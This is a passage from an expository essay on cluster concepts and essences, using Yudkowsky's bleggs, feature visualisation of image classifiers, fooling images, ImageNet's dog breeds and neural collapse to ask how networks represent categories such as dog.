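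On this view, a definition such as "feathered flying things" is meant to direct a listener to the right cluster. If it does that, the fact that penguins don't fly is no objection to it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with what he takes to be Aristotle's approach, under which a man with nine fingers would not be human because humans have ten.

Critics have complained, with some justification, that philosophers had these ideas earlier and that the word "thingspace" cuts readers off from a large literature on vagueness and cluster concepts. Wittgenstein, Rosch and Boyd did publish the main ideas decades before. Critics also say the contrast is unfair to Aristotle, who would have said that having ten fingers is not essential to being human. The geometry is still useful because it prompts readers to ask which dimensions the space has and which objects are in it, and both questions matter for the dumbbells.

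*Neural Categories*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, applies the idea to two invented kinds of object. A typical *blegg* is blue, egg-shaped and furry, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. A typical *rube* is red, cube-shaped and smooth, doesn't glow and contains palladium. Yudkowsky describes two simple networks that could predict an object's unobserved properties from the observed ones.

Network 1 has one unit for each of the five properties and a connection between every pair of units. The connection between two units gets stronger if they are often active together. When the network is given an object that is furry, egg-shaped and reddish purple, activation passes back and forth between the units until it settles, with the units for glowing and for vanadium strongly positive. The network has in effect classified the object as a blegg, although it has no unit for bleggs.

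Network 2 adds a central unit for "blegg or rube", connects each property to it, and leaves out the connections between properties. Activation flows from the observed properties to the central unit, and from there to the unobserved properties.

Network 2 is faster, because it doesn't have to settle, and it needs fewer connections. With 100 properties, Network 1 needs 4,950 connections and Network 2 needs 100. However, Network 2 cannot represent every pattern. If red objects never glow, even when they are furry, egg-shaped and full of vanadium, Network 1 can record this with a strong negative connection between colour and glow, which Network 2 lacks. Network 2 works well only if, once we know whether an object is a blegg, knowing its colour doesn't help us predict whether it glows.

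Suppose we have observed all five properties of the purple egg. Network 1 then has nothing left to compute, but the central unit's activation in Network 2 may still be between blegg and rube. Yudkowsky argued in a sequel that human brains are more like Network 2, and that this is why "but is it *really* a blegg?" feels like a question about the egg even when we already know everything about it. A commenter on *Neural Categories* disagreed, arguing that bleggs and rubes presumably look different because two different processes produce them. The question could therefore mean "which process made this one?", which has an answer.

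### Two clusters and three properties

A small calculation shows how a cluster concept can work and when the leftover question is a real one. Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common, and consider only whether an object is blue, egg-shaped and furry. A blegg has each of these properties with probability 0.9, and a rube has each with probability 0.1. The properties are independent within each cluster, so a blue blegg is no more likely to be furry than a red blegg.

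Before we look at an object, the odds that it is a blegg are 1 to 1. Each property we find multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each one we find missing divides them by 9. With all three properties, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. With two present and one missing, they are 9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 9 to 1.

| Properties present | Share of bleggs | Share of rubes | Odds of blegg to rube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
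| 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 729 to 1 |
| 2 | 24.3% | 2.7% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 24.3% | 1 to 9 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 72.9% | 1 to 729 |

No single property is necessary or sufficient, since an object that lacks any one of them is still very probably a blegg, and an object with only one is probably a rube. But if we call everything with at least two of the properties a blegg, we will be wrong about only 2.8% of objects. So a category can be very useful without a definition in terms of these properties.

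The arithmetic also connects cluster concepts to classifiers. In a two-class classifier, the difference between the class scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each property present adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the difference, and each missing property subtracts the same amount. An ideal classifier for this world would just add up weighted evidence, without checking for an essence.

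An object that is blue and furry but cube-shaped has 9 to 1 odds of being a blegg, so there is a 10% chance that it is a rube. If "blegg" means an object from a particular factory, we could be wrong about where this one came from, and a delivery note could settle the question. If "blegg" only means an object with enough of the three properties, we already know that it has two, and we only have to decide whether two is enough.

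In the factory case, the cluster view comes quite close to the essence view. An object is a blegg because of where it came from, and its visible properties are just evidence of that origin. An essentialist who thinks descent makes an animal a dog could accept every number in the table.

### Which properties get a dimension?

The example assumed that somebody had already chosen the three properties. Zack Davis, who has written about the philosophy of categories, has pointed out that the clusters depend heavily on this choice. We can make almost anything cluster with almost anything else by choosing the right properties. Dolphins cluster with fish if we look at properties connected with living in water, and with other mammals if we look at anatomy and ancestry. The number 2 is closer to 3 than to 12,342 in size, but 2 and 12,342 are both even.

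In an online exchange, John Wentworth, who studies how abstractions arise, agreed with Davis's summary that looking for clusters among properties chosen in advance gets the problem backwards. On their view, we can construct features that cluster from patterns of *conditional independence* in the world, which does not come with a list of features.

In the blegg example, half of all the objects are furry, but 82% of the blue ones are, so blueness is evidence of furriness. Once we know that an object is a blegg, the probability that it is furry is 90% whether it is blue or not. Knowing the cluster accounts for the whole connection between the two properties. Wentworth applied the same idea to the members of a cluster. If the members are scattered around an average in a bell curve, and we know the average and the spread, we learn nothing more about one member by examining another.

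A system that starts with only pixels could therefore look for summaries that make different parts of its data independent in this way, treat those summaries as features, and repeat the process with the features. Davis asked whether it could be "that easy", and Wentworth replied that, roughly speaking, it was. Another participant suspected that people are born with rules about which features to look for. He mentioned an image generator that learns three-dimensional scenes from flat pictures because its designers built in the assumption that pictures come from such scenes.

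This is a better answer than resemblance to the question of what makes a cluster real, because we can check it. But we have to limit the number of clusters. If every object has its own cluster, the cluster determines all of the object's properties, and the independence is trivial. Even two clusters can be too many. It takes seven numbers to describe how often each combination of three yes-or-no properties occurs, and a two-cluster model also has seven adjustable numbers, so data on three properties can seldom refute it. With four properties, the description takes fifteen numbers and the model has only nine, so the model can clearly fail to fit.

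Conditional independence also reveals a common cause, but not what kind. Two factories would produce the pattern, but so might two styles of photography.

### Clusters in the world and clusters in the photographs

A classifier learns from a sample, which may contain clusters that don't exist in the world or miss clusters that do. The blegg example can show both.

Out of 1,000 objects in the blegg world, we should expect about 365 to have all three properties and 365 to have none. The other 270 are mixed, with about 45 for each of the six mixed combinations. Suppose a collector wants a varied set of photographs and takes 45 of each of the eight combinations. In those 360 photographs, half of the blue objects are furry, and so are half of the others. Knowing one property no longer helps us predict another, so the two clusters have disappeared from the photographs, although the factories still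 exist.

Photographers can create clusters that don't exist in the world they photograph. In an imaginary world with no factories, each property is present or absent as if by the toss of a coin, so all eight combinations are equally common and there are no clusters. But photographers there have firm ideas about what looks right, so they photograph objects with all or none of the three properties about eight times as often as mixed ones. Their photographs contain the combinations in almost exactly the same proportions as a fair sample from the blegg world.

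A network trained on these photographs would learn two clusters, however carefully it was trained, because nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two worlds. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the photographers chose their subjects, or take new photographs in a different way. The school-bus experiment was a mild version of this, since the researchers changed what a class looked like by sorting the photographs, without changing any buses. Galton's composites also depended on selection, because his prison portraits included only men whom the police had caught and the courts convicted.

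The arm can therefore count as a mistake on the cluster view, even without a theory of the dumbbell's essence. If dumbbells and arms appear together much more often in the photographs than in the world, a network that relies on arms has learned a cluster that reflects how people photograph dumbbells rather than what dumbbells are usually found with. The fix is to collect a more representative sample.

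It is hard to say what a fair sample of dumbbells would be. If we count by the hour, arms are rare, because most dumbbells are probably on racks or under beds nearly all the time. Arms may be common if we instead count the occasions when someone pays attention to a dumbbell, since people mostly look at dumbbells when they or others are lifting them. Both counts describe the world, but they differ greatly in how common arms are. Which one a classifier should match depends on whether it is meant to inventory a gym's equipment or track what people there are doing.

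## How is a picture of a learned category made?

A classifier stores what it has learned about dogs in millions of parameters, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by reading them. Feature visualisation gets around this with an idea from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, presents the search for images that excite a network's units as the same kind of experiment. With a network, however, we can calculate how to change an image to excite a unit more, instead of trying one image after another.

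### Climbing the class score

To make a picture of the class "dog":

1. Start with an image of random noise. For a classifier that takes images 227 pixels wide and 227 high, this is a list of 154,587 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values.

2. Run the image through the network and note the class score for "dog".

3. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one entry per colour value, which is the rate at which the score would rise if we raised that value alone.

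4. Change all the colour values slightly, each in proportion to its entry in the gradient.

5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the score passes some threshold or after a fixed number of rounds.

If x is the image, s the class score and η (eta) the size of the step, each round replaces x with

x + η · ∂s/∂x.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this method in 2009, hoping it would help people understand "the nature of the functions learned by the network". *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a study of how reliable the pictures are, quotes that line. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the same rule and points out that it finds only a local maximum. Small steps uphill lead to the top of a nearby hill, which may not be the highest.

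Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. For a class c, they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

S_c(I) is the class score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of the pixel values, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily a large sum counts against the image. They had subtracted the average training photograph from every image, so a pixel value of zero meant that the pixel matched the average photograph. The penalty therefore favours images close to that average. They started from an image of all zeros rather than from noise, and added the average photograph back at the end.

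They also tried raising the probability, which can go up just because the other classes' scores fall, but the pictures were less distinct. Raising the score can cause a different problem. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues write that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, so the picture may not show what is special about a hartebeest. They prefer to maximise the logarithm of the probability, which takes the other classes into account and is easier to optimise than the probability.

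### Two related methods

We could also run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the nine or so that activate a unit most. These are at least real photographs, but it is often unclear what in them the unit responds to. If the top photographs show birds on branches, the unit might respond to the birds or to the branches. It can help to cover up part of a photograph and see whether the response falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this method.

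In a case described in their survey, Nguyen and colleagues optimised images until a captioning network produced the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. This could have been a fault of the method, so they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird.

Unlike class visualisation, DeepDream usually starts from a photograph and raises the activity of a whole layer instead of one class score. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019), an essay on neural networks and art, describes the method as maximising the sum of the squares of all the activations in the layer. In one of its examples, a photograph of meatballs becomes dog heads through changes so slight that the two images look nearly the same from a distance. A network trained on photographs of places produces arches and windows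 instead. The dogs suggest that many of the layer's units respond to parts of dogs. They are not pictures of the class "dog", because nobody chooses a category in DeepDream.

### Without an image prior

If we follow the gradient with no other constraint, we usually get a picture that nobody can recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such pictures for AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, although they had hoped for recognisable ones. They mostly used simulated evolution, which changes images at random and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. When each pixel could change independently, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, these images reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of AlexNet's 1,000 classes. Evolving regular patterns worked much better, with a median confidence of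 88% across all classes and many images above 99.99%. Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images.

Still, people who know which class an image was made for can often see why it scored highly. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many of the images repeat one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little.

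Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that AlexNet learned only to tell classes apart. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class, and the region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. An image deep inside the region can get a very high probability of being a starfish without resembling any photograph. A model that also estimated how likely each image was to occur could discount such images.

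This fits neither view of concepts well. An essentialist can say that the network missed what makes something a starfish. But the network doesn't seem to have learned an ordinary cluster concept either, since a lot of one or two properties can make up for lacking all the others.

When the researchers retrained the ImageNet classifier with 9,000 of the images as an extra class called "fooling images", its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. Retraining a classifier of handwritten digits in the same way did not help, even after fifteen rounds.

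### With an image prior

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score for looking unnatural, or to adjust the image between steps. A smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages static. Jitter shifts the image slightly at random before each step, so only patterns that raise the score in several positions remain. The 2015 dumbbell pictures used a simple constraint of this sort.

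These priors improve textures and colours but not the overall arrangement. Pictures of the class "bell pepper" tend to show several pieces of pepper scattered over the image. The classifier may have learned only the shiny skin. Or it may have learned what a whole pepper looks like, and the method may produce the scattered pieces because adding another shiny patch is an easy way to raise the score pixel by pixel.

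We can deal with this by using a learned generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, here 4,096 of them, into a realistic image. We adjust those numbers instead of the pixels, so each step changes the whole image, and the search covers only images the generator can produce. The pictures in the school-bus experiment came from a generator of this kind.

A generator could in principle draw a convincing pepper for a classifier that knew very little about peppers. Nguyen and colleagues tested this concern for colour by training a classifier on photographs with their colour channels swapped. The generator had learned from photographs in normal colours, but the pictures it produced for this classifier had the swapped colours, so it did not override what the classifier had learned about colour. Colour is an easy test, though, and they still describe the wider concern as unresolved in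 their survey.

Even so, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) complain in *VITAL* that current methods often produce unrecognisable pictures full of repeated patterns. Several recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion produce an image that strongly activates the chosen unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that this can find only what words can describe. Its own method steers the image towards higher activation at each step. Four people rated how clearly its pictures of 100 features conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The pictures averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for an older optimisation method and 1.95 for a method based on prompts.

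The ratings came from only four people, and a clear picture may still mislead. The paper acknowledges that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) also uses optimisation, to picture features inside diffusion models themselves.

### One class, several pictures

A bell pepper can be red, green or yellow, and a single picture of the class may mix these colours. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, made ten pictures for each class instead. They sorted a class's roughly 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters, using the network's representations. For each cluster, they averaged the fifteen photographs nearest its centre, much as Galton averaged faces, and started the optimisation from that blurred average.

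The pictures differed greatly. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats inside a cinema and the front of the building by day and by night, and those for "bow tie" showed ties on a white background, on people and on cats. The researchers concluded that classifiers learn the global structure, details and context of objects as well as a few distinguishing marks. The unrecognisable images had suggested that they learn only the marks.

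The researchers acknowledge that some of that structure could come from the averaged photographs, and they call their evidence inconclusive. But the optimisation did more than sharpen its starting image. It once redrew a cheeseburger at a smaller size than in the average. When it started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, it produced what looked like a whole one. When it started from a photograph of a fish and raised the score for "fishing reel", it added more fish rather than a reel.

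The multifaceted pictures therefore weaken the claim that the network has learned only fragments, but they don't show that it needs the whole, because both a coherent cinema and a jumble of repeated patterns can raise a class score. The fish also show that "context" includes things that aren't part of the object. The results suggest that one label can cover several clusters, so a single picture could at best represent one of them.

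### A dog, a wolf and an image prior

An example with two numbers per animal shows how much the prior can contribute. Suppose dogs average (1, 3) on ear floppiness and fur thickness, and wolves average (−1, 3). Each feature varies independently around its average in a bell curve with variance 1, and dogs and wolves are equally common.

For an animal (x₁, x₂), the log-odds of being a dog are half its squared distance from the average wolf minus half its squared distance from the average dog:

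½[(x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 3)²] − ½[(x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 3)²] = 2x₁.

Fur cancels out because it doesn't help tell dogs from wolves. We can use 2x₁ as the class score for "dog" and 0 for "wolf".

Without a prior, the gradient is (2, 0) everywhere, so each step makes the ears floppier, without limit, and leaves the fur at the value the starting noise gave it. This is a simple example of how the unrecognisable images arise.

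We now subtract 0.2 times the squared length and maximise 2x₁ − 0.2(x₁² + x₂²). The slope in the first feature is 2 − 0.4x₁, which is zero at x₁ = 5. The slope in the second is −0.4x₂, which is zero at x₂ = 0. The picture is therefore (5, 0), an animal with ears five times as floppy as the average dog's and a fur value of zero. The classifier gives it a 99.995% probability of being a dog, compared with 88% for the average dog. Only about one real dog in 270,000 would be this far from the average. The number 5 comes from our choice of 0.2, and a weight of 0.1 would have given 10.

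Simonyan and colleagues measure the penalty from the average image, which is (0, 3) here, so the result is (5, 3). The picture has fur again, but the fur comes from the average image, not the classifier.

Next, suppose the prior is a bell curve with a variance of 1 on each feature, centred on (0, 3). We maximise

2x₁ − ½[x₁² + (x₂ − 3)²],

and the optimum is (2, 3). This is a plausible dog, since about 61% of dogs are further from the average, but its ears are still twice as floppy as usual. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends drawing many samples instead of finding one optimum. With the same score and prior, and its guidance strength set to 1, the samples would be scattered around (2, 3).

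The exaggeration would remain even with a perfectly accurate prior. If the prior is the true distribution, half dogs and half wolves, the optimum is about (3, 3). To get the average dog, we also have to replace the score with the logarithm of the probability of "dog". The sum is then highest where dogs are most common, at (1, 3).

| What we raise | Image prior | Resulting picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
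| Class score | None | First feature grows without limit, second stays at its starting value |
| Class score | 0.2 × squared length | (5, 0) |
| Class score | 0.2 × squared distance from the average animal | (5, 3) |
| Class score | Bell curve centred on the average animal, variance 1 | (2, 3) |
| Class score | True distribution of dogs and wolves | About (3, 3) |
| Log of the probability | True distribution of dogs and wolves | (1, 3) |

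*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) calls the optimised image a "prototype" of its class. All six pictures in the table come from the same classifier, but if a prototype is a typical member of the class, only the last picture qualifies, and its fur value still comes entirely from the prior.

### Is exaggeration a way to show an essence?

Some researchers have thought that exaggeration can reveal what matters about a thing, even when it looks like a defect, as the exaggerated ears do. They start from *peak shift*, a finding about animals. In 1959, Harley Hanson published experiments in which pigeons got food for pecking at a 550-nanometre light, but not for pecking at one of slightly longer wavelength. When he later tested them on other colours, they pecked most at around 540 nanometres, so the peak had moved away from the unrewarded wavelength.

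In 1999, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein used peak shift to explain art. For example, a rat that has learned to choose a rectangle over a square will respond even more strongly to a longer, thinner rectangle. They inferred that the rat has learned a rule about being rectangular rather than one particular shape. They argued that a caricaturist does something similar by finding what distinguishes Richard Nixon's face from the average face and amplifying it. The drawing can look more like Nixon than a photograph does. They claimed that much art captures the essence of its subject in this way.

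The dog at (2, 3) fits this pattern. It lies beyond the average dog, on the side away from the wolves. It also resembles an Aristotelian definition, since the prior supplies what dogs and wolves have in common and the score supplies the difference. On this account, the average dog at (1, 3) would be less informative, because it doesn't show which of its features matter.

But which features distinguish dogs depends on the other class. Suppose we replace wolves with cats, whose average is (1, 1). The log-odds become 2x₂ − 4, and with the same penalty of 0.2 times the squared length, the picture is (0, 5). Now the fur is exaggerated and the ears are no longer floppy. The dogs are the same as before, and it is hard to believe that changing the other class changed their essence.

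Exaggeration can also emphasize a feature that is a poor clue to the category. Niko Tinbergen found that newly hatched herring gulls peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a parent's head. We can learn a lot from the rod about what triggers pecking, but very little about what a parent gull is.

### Evans on networks and art

Owain Evans avoids this difficulty because his essay does not claim that exaggerated pictures show essences. He asks whether making and understanding art requires a special instinct or training, or whether ordinary object recognition and general intelligence are enough. His evidence is that classifiers trained almost entirely on photographs can produce stylised images that people recognise. He calls these images *superstimuli* because they activate the network more strongly than ordinary photographs do, and suggests that artists find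 superstimuli for the human visual system by trial and error.

Evans also distinguishes two judgments that people tend to confuse when they argue from peak shift. One is how *typical* a thing is of its category, and the other is how *diagnostic* a feature is of the category, as stripes are of tigers. He cites the idea that beauty is associated with typicality, and the vividness of caricature with diagnosticity. In the example, the dog at (1, 3) is typical, while floppy ears are diagnostic of dogs, at least when the other animals are wolves.

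He finds it surprising that class visualisations look like animals at all, because a network could tell zebras from horses by the stripes and ignore everything else. This seems less surprising with a thousand classes. Fur helps to tell a dog from a goldfish, though not from a wolf, and legs help to tell it from a snake. A classifier with a long and varied list of classes can use most of a dog's visible properties, whether or not dogs have an essence.

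Evans admits that the images lack coherence and emotional expression, and that photographs are already "one step on the road towards art" because people compose and process them for others to look at. He also describes a study from the 1960s in which two professors kept their son from seeing pictures until he was 19 months old. The boy recognised line drawings immediately. This supports the idea that recognising drawings takes no special training, but the study involved only one child, and he had briefly seen some pictures by accident.

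Two readers disagreed with Evans in the comments on *Neural nets as a model for how humans make and understand visual art* (2019), his post on the forum LessWrong about the essay. One, Vaniver, thought people understand stick figures partly because they have long used them to communicate, not just because they can recognise objects. Evans agreed that this history probably plays a part, but replied that people also pick up unfamiliar abstract styles quickly.

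The other, Charlie Steiner, suspected that researchers had in effect trained DeepDream to make art by adjusting its settings until they liked the results. Evans replied that the first pictures were already impressive and that the added constraint was very simple. He is right about the constraint, but Steiner's point still matters for how we read the pictures. Anyone choosing among the six in the table would probably reject (5, 0) and keep (2, 3) because it looks more like a dog, so the resemblance would partly reflect that person's idea of a dog.

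Evans's argument does show that training a network to recognise things can give it enough information to produce recognisable, stylised pictures of them. When such a picture exaggerates a feature, that is evidence that the network uses the feature to tell classes apart. The feature need not be essential to the category, or even part of the thing pictured. If the dogs in the training photographs wore collars and the wolves did not, the same procedure could produce a dog with an enormous collar.

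## How does a trained classifier represent a category such as dog?

The ImageNet classifiers behind most of these pictures have no class score for "dog". The 1,000 classes in the 2012 ImageNet competition instead include 118 breeds of domestic dog, from Chihuahua to Mexican hairless, plus a few wolves and wild dogs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree, and did not allow one class to be an ancestor of another. The list therefore could not include both "Yorkshire terrier" and "dog".

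The figure of 120 breeds often given for the competition comes from the same year's bonus task, whose list added three kinds of wild dog and left out the dalmatian. Most of the breeds were new in 2012, when the organisers replaced 90 other classes to test finer distinctions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the resulting list a rather skewed subset of ImageNet.

So the recipe for picturing a dog by raising the "dog" score needs a different classifier, or a score that we build ourselves. The probability that a photograph shows some dog is the sum of the probabilities of the 118 breeds, and the matching class score is

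s(dog) = ln[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₁₈)].

The gradient of this score is an average of the gradients of the breeds' scores, weighted by each breed's share of the total dog probability. If a terrier scores 6, a beagle scores 3 and the other breeds are negligible, the terrier gets 95% of the weight. Each step then mostly makes the image more like a terrier, which tends to increase the terrier's lead. The result would usually be a picture of one breed, and which breed depends largely on the starting noise.

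### Why DeepDream draws dogs

DeepDream amplifies whatever a layer already responds to, and layers trained on these classes respond to many features that help tell dogs apart. There are 6,903 pairs among 118 breeds, and a unit that responds to ear position or muzzle length helps distinguish many of them, while one that responds to the discs of a dumbbell helps with far fewer distinctions.

This also suggests why the pictures of dogs mostly show faces. One of the 2012 teams, quoted by Rhizome, explained that dogs' bodies bend into many shapes and their heads are the easiest part to detect reliably, so the team searched for the circles of eyes and noses. Göring, Freytag and colleagues (2013) report in *Fine-grained Categorization* that adding a simple head detector to a standard recognition system considerably improved its accuracy on breeds. Those systems had hand-built parts, so they are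 only indirect evidence about what a network learns, but heads are useful to a network trained on the same task for the same reason.

Hawranke and Scherffig, in an essay on DeepDream's dogs, add that dogs took up more of the training data than other objects and that the Yorkshire terrier was the largest class. The claim about the terrier comes from a count on an online forum and seems to be wrong for the competition's training set. No class there has more than 1,300 photographs and most have exactly that many, so the number of dog classes matters more than their size.

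Dog breeds are unusually easy to sort because kennel clubs publish a standard for each one and breeders select for it. In Boyd's terms, the clubs are a mechanism that keeps a cluster of properties together. They also make it harder to separate a cluster from a definition, since someone first wrote down what a Yorkshire terrier should look like and breeders then produced dogs to match.

### A grouping that nobody labelled

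During training, the classes are numbers from 1 to 1,000, and nothing in the labels indicates that two terrier breeds are more alike than a terrier and a fire engine. "Dog" can still emerge as a grouping. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) looked for such groupings in networks' mistakes. For each pair of classes, they counted how often a network mislabeled photographs of one as the other, then arranged the counts in a table with similar classes next to each other.

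More than 98% of AlexNet's mistakes confused one natural object with another or one artefact with another. If the two groups were equally large and the mistakes fell at random, about half would cross from one group to the other. The mistakes also clustered in smaller groups within these two. AlexNet could separate dogs from everything else but often confused certain breeds with each other.

The two large blocks were already visible after one pass through the training data, and features in the early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the final layer did. Telling one breed from another took later layers and more training. When Alsallakh and colleagues added branches to AlexNet trained to name the broad group, the share of photographs whose correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%.

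The features behind these groups are a mixture, so the groups don't show that the network has discovered the kind *dog*. The features often involve shape and pose, and for fishes they involve the background. Some units that respond to wheeled vehicles also respond strongly to mammals, because they detect a pose that both share. For strawberries, the four most relevant units at one layer responded to red things, dotted things, bumpy things and triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries did not activate the unit for red things and were often misclassified, although they are still strawberries, just as Putnam's green lemon is still a lemon.

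The groupings also seem less orderly than people's. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people organise objects on several levels, from fine distinctions to coarse ones, and that vision models do not capture all of these levels accurately. They brought the models' groupings closer to people's by training the models further on human judgments.

Networks also form categories that are not in their list of classes. In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio describes networks trained to label scenes, such as dining rooms, in which some units respond to chairs or tables even though nobody had labelled these objects. He concludes that such categories are "naturally present in the image datasets" rather than made by people. They are present in the datasets, but photographers can introduce clusters that do not exist in the world. López-Rubio himself says that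 the learned categories include an object's usual surroundings, as we would expect of categories learned from photographs rather than from handling chairs.

As with the birds on branches, it is hard to tell which feature of the pictures such a unit responds to. Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that where we see an aeroplane, a unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Likewise, all the photographs that activate a "dog unit" may also show two dark circles above a third, the eyes and nose, and the unit may be responding to that pattern.

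### Neural collapse

The layer just before the class scores has a simpler structure, at least for the training photographs. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020 and named it *neural collapse*. They kept training networks after these had stopped making mistakes on their training data, using seven standard image collections with equally large classes. Four things happened together:

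1. The representations of each class's photographs shrank towards their average. In a network with a class "dog", every training photograph of a dog would end up with nearly the same list of numbers, whatever its pose or colour.

2. The class averages spread out evenly, at equal distances from the overall average and at equal angles to each other.

3. The weights that the network uses to compute each class score lined up with that class's average.

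4. The network in effect chose the class whose average was nearest.

We can work out the angle in step 2. Measure the average of each of K classes from the overall average, so that the K arrows add up to zero. If every arrow has length L and every pair is separated by the angle θ, the squared length of their sum is

K·L² + K(K − 1)·L²·cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(K − 1).

Three classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart. With 1,000 classes, the angle is just over 90°.

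Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3. Let h be the representation of a photograph and m the average of some class, both measured from the overall average. The squared distance between them is

‖h − m‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·m + ‖m‖².

The first term does not depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class because the arrows are equally long. So the class with the nearest average has the largest h·m and, by step 3, the highest score.

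Each class collapses into a tight cluster, and the network sorts images by their distance from the cluster centres, much as prototype theory says people do. These clusters don't have to reflect any in the world, so they don't establish the view that there are only clusters. In 2021, Zhihui Zhu and colleagues trained networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and networks that were large enough collapsed in the same way. Collapse therefore shows how a network stores labels after long training, but not whether the labelled things belong together.

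The geometry of a fully collapsed network does not favour either side. All the training dogs have the same representation, so no dog is more typical than any other. An essentialist could cite this as support, since it is closer to Aristotle's picture of a kind than to Rosch's. But the argument would be poor, because the random heaps have "essences" of the same sort.

Full collapse would also destroy the grouping of breeds. If all the category averages are equally far apart, a Yorkshire terrier is as far from a Norfolk terrier as from a fire engine. The network's mistakes on new photographs still show which breeds resemble each other, because the collapse does not extend to those photographs. In 2022, Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran found that collapse often occurs on the training photographs but not on new ones, and called it primarily a product of optimisation. In some of their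 experiments, longer training made the last layer's features less useful for a new task.

Some detail also remains after the collapse on training photographs. In 2023, Yongyi Yang and colleagues trained a network on ten kinds of photograph, grouped into five pairs with one label per pair. The representations seemed to collapse into five points, but by clustering the small variation that remained, the researchers recovered the original ten kinds with 93% accuracy on test photographs. So a network trained on the single label "dog" may still represent terriers and hounds differently.

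### Prototypes or examples?

If networks sort objects roughly as people do, their representations should help predict which photographs people disagree about. In 2020, Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths tested this with more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 small photographs, about fifty for each. The photographs came from ten categories, including dog, cat and truck, and people chose the category that fitted best. Nearly everyone agrees about some photographs, but a blurry picture of a dog may get a fair number of votes for cat.

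The researchers took representations of the photographs from several networks and other methods, then applied prototype and exemplar models to them. Rich representations combined with flexible psychological models gave the best predictions. Simple prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, although exemplar models have usually done better in laboratory experiments.

A small identity helps to explain this. If a category has n examples e₁ to eₙ with average m, then for any new point x,

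(1/n) · Σ‖x − eᵢ‖² = ‖x − m‖² + V,

where V is the examples' average squared distance from m. V doesn't depend on x, so a model that remembers every example but uses only the average squared distance is a prototype model with a different constant for each category. Real exemplar models count close examples more heavily, which makes a difference when a category consists of several separate clumps. Medin and Schaffer designed their strings of 1s and 0s to separate the two theories. A trained network has already pulled each category together, so the theories have less to disagree about. This means that the tie is partly a fact about the representations, and does not show that people store prototypes.

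Exemplar models can also use a network's activity as their input. Guest and Love (2019), in *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, stored examples as the activity of one layer of a classifier and sorted new images by their correlation with the stored ones, then repeated this for every layer. In one test, the model judged whether an object was more like another of the same shape or one of the same colour. It chose by shape, as children often do, when it used advanced layers, and by colour when it used early layers. The same method suggested that pigeons trained to sort medical images relied on very simple visual patterns. Guest and Love were testing which layer best matches a learner, so their results don't show whether people store examples.

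Typicality judgments test how a classifier represents a category more directly than category judgments do. In 2015, Brenden Lake and colleagues found that networks trained only to classify could predict a good deal about how people rated the typicality of photographs of everyday objects, while simpler image features could not. But a network and a person may give similar ratings for different reasons. A network may rate a beagle as a typical dog because of its outline and colouring, while a person may do so partly because beagles are pets. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions behind people's and a network's similarity judgments, and found that visual properties dominated the network's much more than the people's.

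### Buckner on abstraction

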